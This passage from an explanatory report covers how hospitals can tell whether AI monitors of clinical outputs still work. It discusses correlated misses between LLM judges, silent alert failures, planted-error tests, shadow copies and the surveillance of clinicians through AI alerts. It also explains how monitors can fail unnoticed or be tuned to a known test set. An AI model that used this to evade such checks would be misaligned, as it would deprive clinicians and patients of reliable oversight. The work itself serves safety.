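Collaco and colleagues could give the same exchanges, instructions and evidence to a judge from another model family. If that judge also missed about 10% of the errors, and the two judges' misses were independent, only three or four errors would get past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 19 would. That difference is large enough to detect without new patient data, and the comparison would require only one more model's verdict on the 1,285 exchanges.

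They could then change one thing at a time. Running the original judge without its knowledge base would show how much the extra evidence contributed, and running a short set of fixed rules would show how many of the 35 missed errors could be caught without a language model. Finally, they could plant errors of the same types in some of the 928 correct responses and compare the judge's sensitivity to those with its sensitivity to the assistant's own mistakes. If it caught 95% of the planted errors but 80% of the natural ones, hospitals would have to discount the results of every test based on planted errors, including most of those that vendors are likely to show them.

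## How can anyone tell that a monitor has stopped working?

A monitor may get worse the week after it is tested. In the hypothetical hospital with 100,000 outputs a month, the monitor normally raises 7,365 alerts, of which staff confirm 400 as real errors. Suppose they confirm only 200 one month. The AI systems the monitor checks may have improved and made half as many harmful errors, or the monitor's sensitivity may have halved.

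| | Normal month | AI systems make half as many errors | Monitor's sensitivity falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 7,365 | 7,183 | 7,165 |
| Real errors among the alerts | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs that the monitor passes | 100 | 50 | 300 |

The last two columns differ by 250 harmful outputs but only 18 alerts, which is less than the ordinary variation between months. A chart of total alerts would show a dip of under 3% in either case, because most alerts were always false alarms. A committee that also saw the confirmed errors might well credit the vendor with an improvement.

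### Alerts that stopped for years

The best-documented silent failures involve older software. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. These alerts used fixed rules, but an AI monitor also depends on drug codes, data feeds and upgrades.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
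|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions to the rule | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
| Reminders across the record system | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | 859,182 extra alerts | Days |
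| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a reboot | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

Doctors quickly complained about the extra alerts. (One healthy two-month-old boy's record recommended a mammogram.) Nobody complained about the missing ones.

The amiodarone failure was especially hard to see because patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the number of alerts did not change for the first year. It then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the investigators discovered the fault by chance while demonstrating the alert on test patients.

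The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts, and the lead alert stood out. Somebody had already removed the stray conditions, again without recording it, so the alert had broken and recovered without anyone noticing. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Of 29 hospital informatics chiefs who answered a survey, 27 had seen at least one malfunction of this kind. They were volunteers from a mailing list, so the true share could be lower. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including problems after code changes and upgrades.

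### Five ways to lose a monitor

A broken data feed could suddenly disable the potassium monitor. Suppose the laboratory starts sending potassium results under a new code, but the monitor still searches for the old one and finds no results. If its designers treated a missing result as no cause for concern, the monitor will pass every potassium order. If they made it flag missing results instead, the same fault will cause many false alarms, which are annoying but prompt someone to investigate.

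A hospital can catch this failure without knowing which orders were wrong. If the monitor normally finds a potassium result for 97% of orders and today finds one for 3%, something has broken. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that puts such checks under "system integrity", separate from a tool's performance and its impact on patients and clinicians. Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do.

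A vendor's update can make a monitor miss more harmful outputs while appearing to improve it. Suppose a new version cuts the false-alarm rate from 7% to 4% but also cuts sensitivity from 80% to 60%. Monthly alerts fall by about 42%, which staff will welcome, but the monitor misses 200 harmful outputs, twice as many as before. If the vendor hosts the software and doesn't announce the change, nobody at the hospital has a reason to retest the monitor.

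Drift can reduce a monitor's sensitivity even when its own software stays the same. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time and whose positive predictions were right less often. A monitor's sensitivity may also change because the system it watches changes. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 95% of 400 easy errors and 20% of 100 hard ones. If an update to the ordering agents eliminates 300 of the easy errors, the monitor catches 115 of the remaining 200, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to under 58%. Patients are slightly safer, since 85 harmful outputs pass instead of 100, but anyone relying on the old 80% would overestimate how much protection the monitor gives.

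Staff may also stop responding to alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors respond less to colonoscopy prompts as procedures go on. In the hypothetical hospital, where only one alert in 18 is real, ignoring alerts is an understandable habit. If staff open only half of them, they miss 200 of the 400 errors the monitor catches. Adding the 100 errors the monitor itself misses brings the total to 300, the same as if its sensitivity had halved. No test of the software would detect this, so the hospital also has to record what staff do with each alert.

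The last cause is that the ground truth arrives late or never. If the hospital judges a monitor by whether patients return within 30 days, it cannot fully assess a fault that starts on 1 March until April. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI errors often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups.

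### When a correct alert counts as false

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Suppose an alert warns of sepsis at 2 pm, a doctor gives antibiotics within half an hour, and the patient's organs never fail. The record then shows an alert but no sepsis, so an analyst counts the alert as a false alarm. The readmission model in the heart failure example looked inaccurate for the same reason.

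A sepsis monitor can appear more accurate when staff start ignoring its alerts, even though it has stopped helping patients. Suppose 30 of every 100 alerts concern patients who will develop sepsis unless treated, and prompt treatment prevents ten of those cases, so the records show only 20 correct alerts. If staff then ignore the alerts, all 30 patients develop sepsis, and the measured share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%.

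Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the FDA, call the general problem "interfering medical interventions" in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*. Their example is a hypothetical algorithm that predicts whether a patient will have nausea after surgery, both with and without an anti-nausea drug. If the algorithm works, the patients whom doctors leave untreated are mostly at low risk, so its predictions of no nausea look more reliable among them than they would among all patients. This can delay the detection of a decline in the algorithm's performance.

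Randomly assigning patients to treatment would remove this bias. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals might accept this for nausea, because it isn't life-threatening. Randomization would be much harder to justify for sepsis.

The potassium monitor can mostly avoid the problem because it checks a present fact instead of predicting a future event. A pharmacist can compare a 400 mEq order with the dosing instruction and confirm that the order was wrong, even if somebody cancelled it in time. Hospitals should score a monitor's verdicts against the orders wherever they can, and rely on patient outcomes only where there is no other standard.

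### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model monitors patients rather than another AI system, but its history shows how long a weak alarm can stay in use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, and called this substantially worse than Epic had reported.

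Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

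Alert counts reveal little about accuracy, as the pandemic showed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the model had got worse.

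Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, which it released in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems.

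| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. If Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14, had used the 37 from another site, its model would have caught fewer cases without any fault in the software. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

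The feedback problem could make version 2 look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as possibly infected if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to do both. Version 2 triggered the alerts during the study while version 1 ran silently, so any such effect would probably favour version 2. But sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely.

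In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Reading what the monitor passed

Staff can also look for missed errors by reading a random sample of the outputs that the monitor passed. In a normal month about 0.11% of these are harmful, so staff who read 1,000 will find about one on average. The chance that they find none is (1 − 0.00108)^1,000, or about 34%, so finding none is weak evidence that the monitor is working.

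If sensitivity falls to 40%, about 0.32% of passed outputs are harmful, and the same audit finds about three instead of one, a difference that chance can easily hide. If the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds three or more, it will investigate a healthy monitor in about 10% of months and miss the failing one in about 37%.

Reading 1,000 outputs at five minutes each takes 83 hours. An audit of 4,000 outputs with a threshold of nine would take 333 hours a month but would be much more reliable, with about a 3% chance of a needless investigation and a 90% chance of detecting the fall. These figures assume that the reader recognises every harmful output, and the evidence on clinicians gives little reason to expect that.

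A second monitor can help staff find more errors per output they read. Suppose it catches half of the errors that the first one misses and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless outputs. If staff read 1,000 outputs that the first monitor passed and the second flagged, they will find about eight harmful ones in a normal month and about 23 if the first monitor's sensitivity has halved, a gap large enough to tell the two cases apart. This audit can't find errors that both monitors miss, so the hospital should also keep reading a small random sample.

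### Planting errors

A hospital can also test its own monitor with planted errors, as Ghafouri did with the judges. If staff plant 200 errors and the monitor catches 160, its estimated sensitivity is 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points.

Detecting a large fall in sensitivity takes far fewer planted errors. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% catches about 16 of 20 planted errors, and one with 40% catches about eight. If the hospital investigates whenever the monitor catches 12 or fewer, it will investigate a monitor that is still at 80% about 3% of the time and one that has fallen to 40% about 98% of the time. Twenty planted errors can detect the fall better than reading 4,000 outputs because the hospital already knows the right answer for each and doesn't have to search for rare mistakes.

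The hospital would need more planted errors to detect a smaller drop. For an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 80% to 75%, it would need more than 500. If staff divide 200 planted errors evenly among eight kinds, there are only 25 of each, and the margin of error for any one kind is about 16 percentage points.

Staff can also spread the test over time. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which add up evidence until it crosses a limit. Suppose staff plant ten errors a week. Each week they subtract four from the number of misses and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it goes negative. A healthy monitor misses about two a week, so the total stays near zero. If sensitivity falls to 40%, the monitor misses about six a week and the total climbs by about two. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches four, staff would usually learn of the failure within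 two or three weeks.

The main weakness of testing with planted errors is that somebody has to think of the error first. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert for patients prescribed more than one anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots). The alert was set to ignore combinations given by different routes, so a patient prescribed one anticoagulant as a tablet and another as an injection got no warning. A tester who planted an order for two anticoagulant tablets would have concluded that the alert worked.

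### Live records and shadow copies

Planting errors in live care is dangerous. If the monitor and the clinician both miss a planted 400 mEq order, a nurse may give the dose to a patient. Even if a pharmacist holds the order, another doctor may see it in the chart and change the patient's treatment, or another AI system may copy it into a summary. Staff who respond to a fake emergency have less time for a real one and may dismiss the next real alert as a test.

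A hospital can avoid most of this by testing on a shadow copy. It duplicates its record system and monitor, disconnects the copy from the pharmacy, and plants the errors in the copy, so no planted order can reach a patient.

The copy is useful only if it matches the live system. If the IT team raises the alert threshold in the live monitor but not in the copy, the test will keep reporting the sensitivity at the old threshold. The copy may also have its own data feed, which continues to work when the live one breaks. A few fictional patients in the live system would help, provided that staff block their orders from the pharmacy and exclude them from bills and statistics. Test patients revealed the amiodarone fault, and a nightly check on one of them could have found it three years sooner. Neither approach shows whether clinicians respond to an alert.

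### Giving a monitor a reason to work

Planted errors also bear on Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians. A manager who pays a guard for reporting no trouble gives the guard a reason not to look. In 2012, Rahman proposed that the manager occasionally tell a worker in secret to misbehave, and reward the guard for reporting it. The manager knows what the guard should have found, so a guard who doesn't look will lose rewards, and the manager doesn't need a second guard to watch the first.

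In a simplified version, a pharmacist reviews orders, and reading each one carefully takes a minute. The hospital plants errors in 1% of orders and rewards the pharmacist for each one caught. A careful reader catches 80% of them, so reading an order carefully has a 0.8% chance of earning the reward. That is worth the effort only if the reward is worth more than 125 minutes of the pharmacist's time.

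The pharmacist could also collect every reward by flagging every order without reading it, so wrong flags need a penalty. With a reward worth 150 minutes and a penalty of two minutes for each wrong flag, careful reading gains the pharmacist an average of 0.2 minutes per order if none of their flags are wrong. Passing every order unread gains nothing, and flagging every order loses about half a minute per order. The hospital can plant errors less often, but if it halved the rate, it would have to double the reward.

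This scheme applies best to human reviewers, because they can save effort by not reading. Most pharmacists have better reasons to protect patients than a bonus, and one who feels spied on may do worse. A hospital could instead give reviewers credit in performance reviews or tell them how many planted errors they caught. Either way, the scheme fails if whoever plants the errors warns the reviewer.

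A hospital can also base part of a vendor's pay on how many planted errors the vendor's monitor catches. That gives the vendor a reason to test its updates and fix its feeds, but also to tune the monitor to the hospital's test. So the hospital would have to keep the errors secret and write new ones regularly.

When a hospital does the monitoring, someone else has to plant the test errors, because a hospital that writes its own test can choose easy ones. An accreditor could bring a sealed set of errors, run them on the hospital's shadow copy, and give credit for the failures the hospital finds and reports. Someone would still have to check the accreditor, which they could do by opening the sealed set afterwards and seeing whether the errors were realistic.

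A reward for catching planted errors won't make a language model work harder, because the model doesn't skip orders to save effort. The incentive has to go to the people who choose, maintain and update the monitor. Planted errors can still measure the model's sensitivity, and developers can train it on them, but after that training, its score on similar errors is a poor guide to how well it catches other kinds.

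### Choosing among the methods

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing separately for changes in the incoming data and for falls in performance, which is sensible because the two need different evidence.

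| Method | Cost | Delay | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inputs and alerts | Very low | Hours to days | Broken feeds and alerts that stop abruptly | A monitor that still raises many false alarms but catches fewer errors |
| Seeded errors in a shadow copy | Low, once staff have built the copy and written the errors | Hours after each test | Lower sensitivity after an update or a change of settings | Unforeseen errors, faults only in the live system, and ignored alerts |
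| Random audit | About 83 hours per 1,000 outputs | A month or more | Any missed error that the reader can recognise | Moderate falls in sensitivity, and ignored alerts |
| Second monitor | Another licence, plus time to review disagreements | Days | Failures that affect only one of the two | A shared data feed or blind spot |
| Outcome tracking | High, because it needs linked records and analysts | Weeks to months | Harm to patients, including harm from ignored alerts | Harm that treatment or incomplete records hide |
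| Incident reports | Low | Irregular, and often after harm | Serious or unexpected failures | Errors that nobody notices or links to the monitor |

Incident reports give poor early warning. Of 266 machine-learning device reports cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. But a report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

A hospital with few staff should probably start with daily counts and about 20 planted errors a week, and repeat the planted errors after every known update. It should also record how many alerts staff open and what they do next, because the software tests don't cover that. Any remaining staff time is best spent on audits. The hospital can then add each harmful output found through an audit or incident report to its set of planted errors, so it will know sooner if the monitor misses that kind again.

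## What happens when AI monitors the clinicians?

A hospital that records how staff respond to each alert learns whether its AI monitor protects patients, but it also builds a file on its staff. The file shows which doctors dismissed warnings, how often, and how they compare with their colleagues. The hospital expects many of the same people to catch the AI's mistakes, and they may be less willing to overrule it if each disagreement counts against them.

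AI that monitors clinicians can advise them or score them. Advice reaches clinicians while they can still change the decision, and they can reject it. A score usually goes out later, to someone else who may use it for discipline, pay or staffing. The same alerts can do both, as they did at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi.

### AI Consult's traffic lights

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care at Penda. Their record system includes AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies described here. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the model the record so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

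| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to obey it. If the officer changes the record, AI Consult checks it again and may return a different colour.

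Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Among visits in the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Errors were common in both groups. The published figures imply that, by the physicians' standard, about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it contained a treatment error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

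Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check of any part of the record was still red. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those whose alerts Penda had hidden. Penda then started coaching clinicians and tracking the share of visits each one left in red. It sent clinicians their own rates and their decile among colleagues. The rate dropped to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed around 40% among those who didn't.

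The ranking may well have helped patients. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group during the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% lower once the ranking and coaching had begun. But Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

The score also improved far more than the care did. A manager who looked only at the score would have thought clinicians had halved their serious mistakes, when treatment errors had fallen by about an eighth. One reason is that red alerts cover only some errors. Another may be that AI Consult reads only the record, so a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient differently. LLM raters found a larger fall in treatment errors (19% to 22%) than physicians did, and Korom and colleagues raise the similar possibility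 that this was because the clinicians had been writing their notes for an LLM to check.

### Two deaths and the alerts before them

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and two of them concerned deaths. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used AI Consult correctly.

One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician in the group without the tool. AI Consult was running silently for that group, so the clinician never saw the several red alerts it generated calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

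The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The red alerts recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the infant's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

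So neither death is a documented case of a clinician ignoring a warning, although the paper reports that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some other cases. This matters to anyone who uses such logs to judge staff, because a disciplinary panel with only the infant's list of red alerts could easily have concluded that the clinician dismissed them.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) began the 9,691-patient trial mentioned earlier, with patients' health as its main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

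Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure.

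The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse in the raw figures. These invented figures show how that can happen.

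| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the total is higher with it. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, though each clinic's estimate was very imprecise.

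### Why better notes did not mean healthier patients

In the trial, as in the earlier study, expert reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they rated a treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Higher ratings might not mean fewer treatment failures, for several reasons.

The main reason is that most patients recover despite treatment errors. Reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed in only about 2% of visits in the trial. Even if an error caused every one of those failures, cutting errors by 13% would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting a change that small would take more than 40,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial around a drop from 2% to 1%.

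The trial also tested the tool without the pressure Penda had applied before, and clinicians got no extra incentives to follow the advice. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and may have kept good habits from it, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

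The panel considered 92% of the advice in the red alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. It judged the clinicians' responses unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed at least part of it. A log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss most of the responses the panel objected to.

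Another possible explanation is that the reviewers were partly rewarding better notes. At the end of the earlier study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. Reviewers who see only the record can't know whether a fuller note reflects a more careful examination.

### When the reviewer has met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports on a study in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. They could revise the plan after reading an LLM's comments. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

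After getting the LLM's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the LLM helped them provide better care. Three academic physicians who reviewed notes on 59 of the patients preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference.

| Who judged the plans | What they had to go on | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice |
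|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Written notes and test results | 63% | Down 16 points |
| On-site physicians, the same 59 | Their own examination as well | 93% | Down 4 points, which could be chance |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Their own examination as well | 64% | Down 1 point, which could be chance |

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the first plan very harmful or seen a large change between versions, so the first two rows do not represent all patients. The disagreement was mostly about uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics saw more benefit in the extra care. The academics had more training and could have been right, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient would not take the tablets.

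Laboratory tests don't depend on either group's opinion, and they gave mixed results. After the LLM's advice, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one (about 4%) was positive, whereas broad screening of patients with symptoms found anaemia in 11%. The health workers also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of them for patients who did not have malaria. In the other case, the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

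The health workers were barely selective about which advice they followed. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the on-site physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the suggestions. A manager who scored the workers on how much advice they followed would therefore have learned almost nothing about how well they chose.

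The difference between Penda and Kano is the best argument I know against scoring clinicians on following AI advice before anyone has checked that advice independently. Pressure to comply probably helped at Penda, where the panel approved of most red alerts, but in Kano it would have pushed health workers towards bad suggestions nearly as often as good ones.

### Scores for prescribers, charts and missing drugs

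Prescription-monitoring scores, which rate patients, can also put pressure on prescribers. US states keep records of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and NarxCare, a commercial product, uses them to score patients' risk of opioid misuse or overdose. Prescribers can see the score and the prescriptions behind it. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient knows that anyone reviewing the case will also see the score.

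Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared one of these scores, NarxCare's Narcotic Score, with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The vendor, Bamboo Health, reports that the researchers had no relationship with the company and recruited 1,523 people who were picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies. One of the study's leaders called the score a useful initial screening tool. That supports using it to start a conversation with a patient, but not to judge the doctor, who may simply treat more people in severe pain.

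Epic's record software has a similar score. *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* tested it on 704,764 primary care patients. Only about one in ten patients it flags as high-risk goes on to have an adverse outcome, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. A doctor who refused opioids to all flagged patients to protect their own record would turn away about nine patients who would not have had that outcome for each one who would.

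Prescribers are free to disregard these scores. In its overview, Bamboo Health requires a medical professional to review its overdose score using independent judgement, and acknowledges that some risk factors are missing from the data. But disregarding a score doesn't correct it, so if a pharmacy has recorded a prescription under the wrong patient, the next doctor will see the same wrong score.

Automated chart review comes closer to grading the clinician. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models check the visit notes for errors, using the same instructions as the physicians. On history-taking, the models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. That standard is easy to meet, because two physicians who read the same note often disagreed. On treatment, the kappa between physicians (their agreement beyond chance) was 0.22. If each physician finds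 an error in about half of visits, a kappa of 0.22 means they disagree on roughly four visits in ten.

The team that built and studied AI Consult also did this validation. It was for research and used notes without names, so no clinician had a grade to contest. A hospital that used the same method for peer review would attach names to judgements on which two qualified physicians would often disagree. It also couldn't tell from the notes whether the clinician had seen something in the patient that justified the decision.

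Drug-diversion software looks for staff who may be stealing controlled drugs, for example by comparing what a nurse takes from a dispensing cabinet with the doses recorded for patients. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 nurses, ten of whom are stealing opioids, and its software flags 80% of those ten and 2% of everyone else. It will flag eight thieves and about 40 innocent nurses. Some of the 40 may have been flagged because they work nights on a surgical ward, where patients need more opioids. The hospital should therefore check the cabinet records before suspending anyone the software flags. Before relying on the software at all, it should ask who tested it and whether they compared its flags with confirmed thefts or only with earlier suspicions.

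### What nurses and hospitals say about automated staffing

Nurses have objected most publicly to software that schedules them. Timpani, which the hospital company HCA Healthcare developed with the data company Palantir, forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead and assigns shifts. The question of whether nurses can challenge a machine's decision applies here too, even though Timpani doesn't grade their clinical work.

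*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes nurses' experiences with Timpani and other tools. The AI Now Institute, which employs Wells and Park, calls its health research "action-oriented", so this is advocacy research. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the evidence comes from focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against hospital AI.

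Nurses in the focus groups said Timpani had assigned them six shifts in a row and ignored requests for days off. One said it had left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. "Luke", a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, said that a team in Nashville controlled the schedule, that nobody at his hospital could change it, and that he could reach the team only through the app. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common such experiences are.

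HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it, and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences. It also objected that the views of 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable basis for judging the tool. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software helps hospitals and prevents deaths, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026).

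Both accounts could be true. If HCA's nurses state a million preferences, a 98% success rate still leaves 20,000 unmet. Local managers may have the power to override the schedule, but that does Luke little good if he doesn't know whom to ask. The 98% figure also doesn't show whether each shift had enough nurses. HCA could settle much of this by publishing how often managers request overrides, how often they get them, and how actual staffing compares with the forecast.

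Staffing also affects how well people can check AI, since a nurse with twice as many patients is less likely to catch a wrong order.

Other evidence suggests that many nurses feel watched. In a September 2026 survey covered in Becker's (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. An April 2026 AI Now Institute report criticises AI-driven pricing and performance surveillance in apps that hire out nurses by the shift. That report is also advocacy, and it doesn't establish how often scores lower nurses' pay.

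### What a fair process needs

A fair process starts with telling clinicians, before collecting data on them, what the monitor records, who will see the data, and whether anyone may use it for discipline, pay or staffing. If a hospital introduces a tool as private advice and later uses its logs in a disciplinary case, staff will reasonably distrust the next tool. They may also avoid leaving a trace, for instance by typing the diagnosis only after deciding on the treatment.

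The clinician also needs access to the evidence. For an alert, this means the exact text, the record as the software read it at that moment, the software version, and proof that the alert appeared on the screen. The infant's death at Penda shows why that proof is needed. For a ranking, the clinician needs to know how many cases it is based on. In the Penda study, the typical clinician with AI Consult had about 35 visits a week. If a clinician's true left-in-red rate is 20%, their rate in a single week could easily fall between 7% and 33%, so a weekly ranking would mostly reflect chance.

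Someone who isn't bound by the score should then review the case. Reviewers should read the record and hear the clinician's account before they see the score, because automation bias affects reviewers too. The reviewer needs the power to cancel the score and correct the file, and shouldn't be the manager who bought the software. Physicians often disagree about treatment errors, so one reviewer is too few for a decision that could end a career. Two reviewers working separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would be safer.

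In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at facilities that use automated scores to predict patients' risks and needs said they could not change those scores to reflect their own judgement. A hospital that doesn't let nurses correct a patient's score seems unlikely to make it easy to correct an automated score of a nurse's work.

Finally, the hospital should record the monitor's error rate and give it to anyone the monitor has flagged. Korom and colleagues published something close to this when they compared AI Consult's final colour with the physicians' ratings.

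| Part of the visit | Visits with an error when the final colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

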